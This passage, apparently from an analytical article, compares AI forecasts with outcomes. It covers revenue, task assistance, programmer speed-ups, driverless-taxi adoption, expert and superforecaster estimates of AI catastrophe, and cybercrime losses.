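Other forecasters expected far too much progress. The anonymous AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public claims. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true on time. The failed predictions included claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site looks for the loudest predictions, which tend to be the boldest, so its 20% success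 rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd's impression is that company leaders have been slightly too optimistic, with developments they expected in six months usually taking between six and 18.

### Money, work and harm

Measures of AI's effects on the world are more relevant to catastrophe than test scores are, and forecasters' record on them is mixed. They have underestimated revenue more than once. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even "AI 2027" put the leading company's rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

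Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he says there hasn't been one. This status-quo forecast was right even though AI improved much faster than they had expected.

AI also helped programmers less than some enthusiasts believed. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025 because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The group thinks the speed-up reached the level it had estimated only in late 2025, and it is still very uncertain about the size.

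Driverless taxis will test whether the use of AI lags behind its abilities. They provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert on the institute's panel expects 7.3% in 2027. Mayland expects 2.2%, which assumes that the share doubles every year, and three more doublings give his forecast of 17.3% for 2030. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies still have to build the cars and win over regulators one city at a time. If he is right about taxis, a superforecaster will have correctly expected faster progress in mathematics than the experts did, and slower growth in driverless taxis.

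Most forecasts of serious harm have not yet resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters gave the highest median, so whatever kept their XPT estimates of extinction low doesn't make them dismiss every kind of AI disaster.

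The experts' estimates of a much larger catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, their median is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% and 10%. People who have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress may therefore be underestimating the risk by their own estimates, because they give too little weight to the scenario they consider more dangerous. An expert who accepts both figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%, ignoring anything between the two scenarios. If the chance of rapid progress is actually 50%, the overall risk is 6%.

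Sceptics reply that governments will act when they see danger, a claim that has had an early and ambiguous test. The median panelist gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

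Cybercrime should provide earlier evidence about harm. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion respectively by 2031. These losses are the sum of a great many separate crimes, so if the pattern from hydrogen and carbon capture holds, they should grow more slowly than AI's hacking scores.
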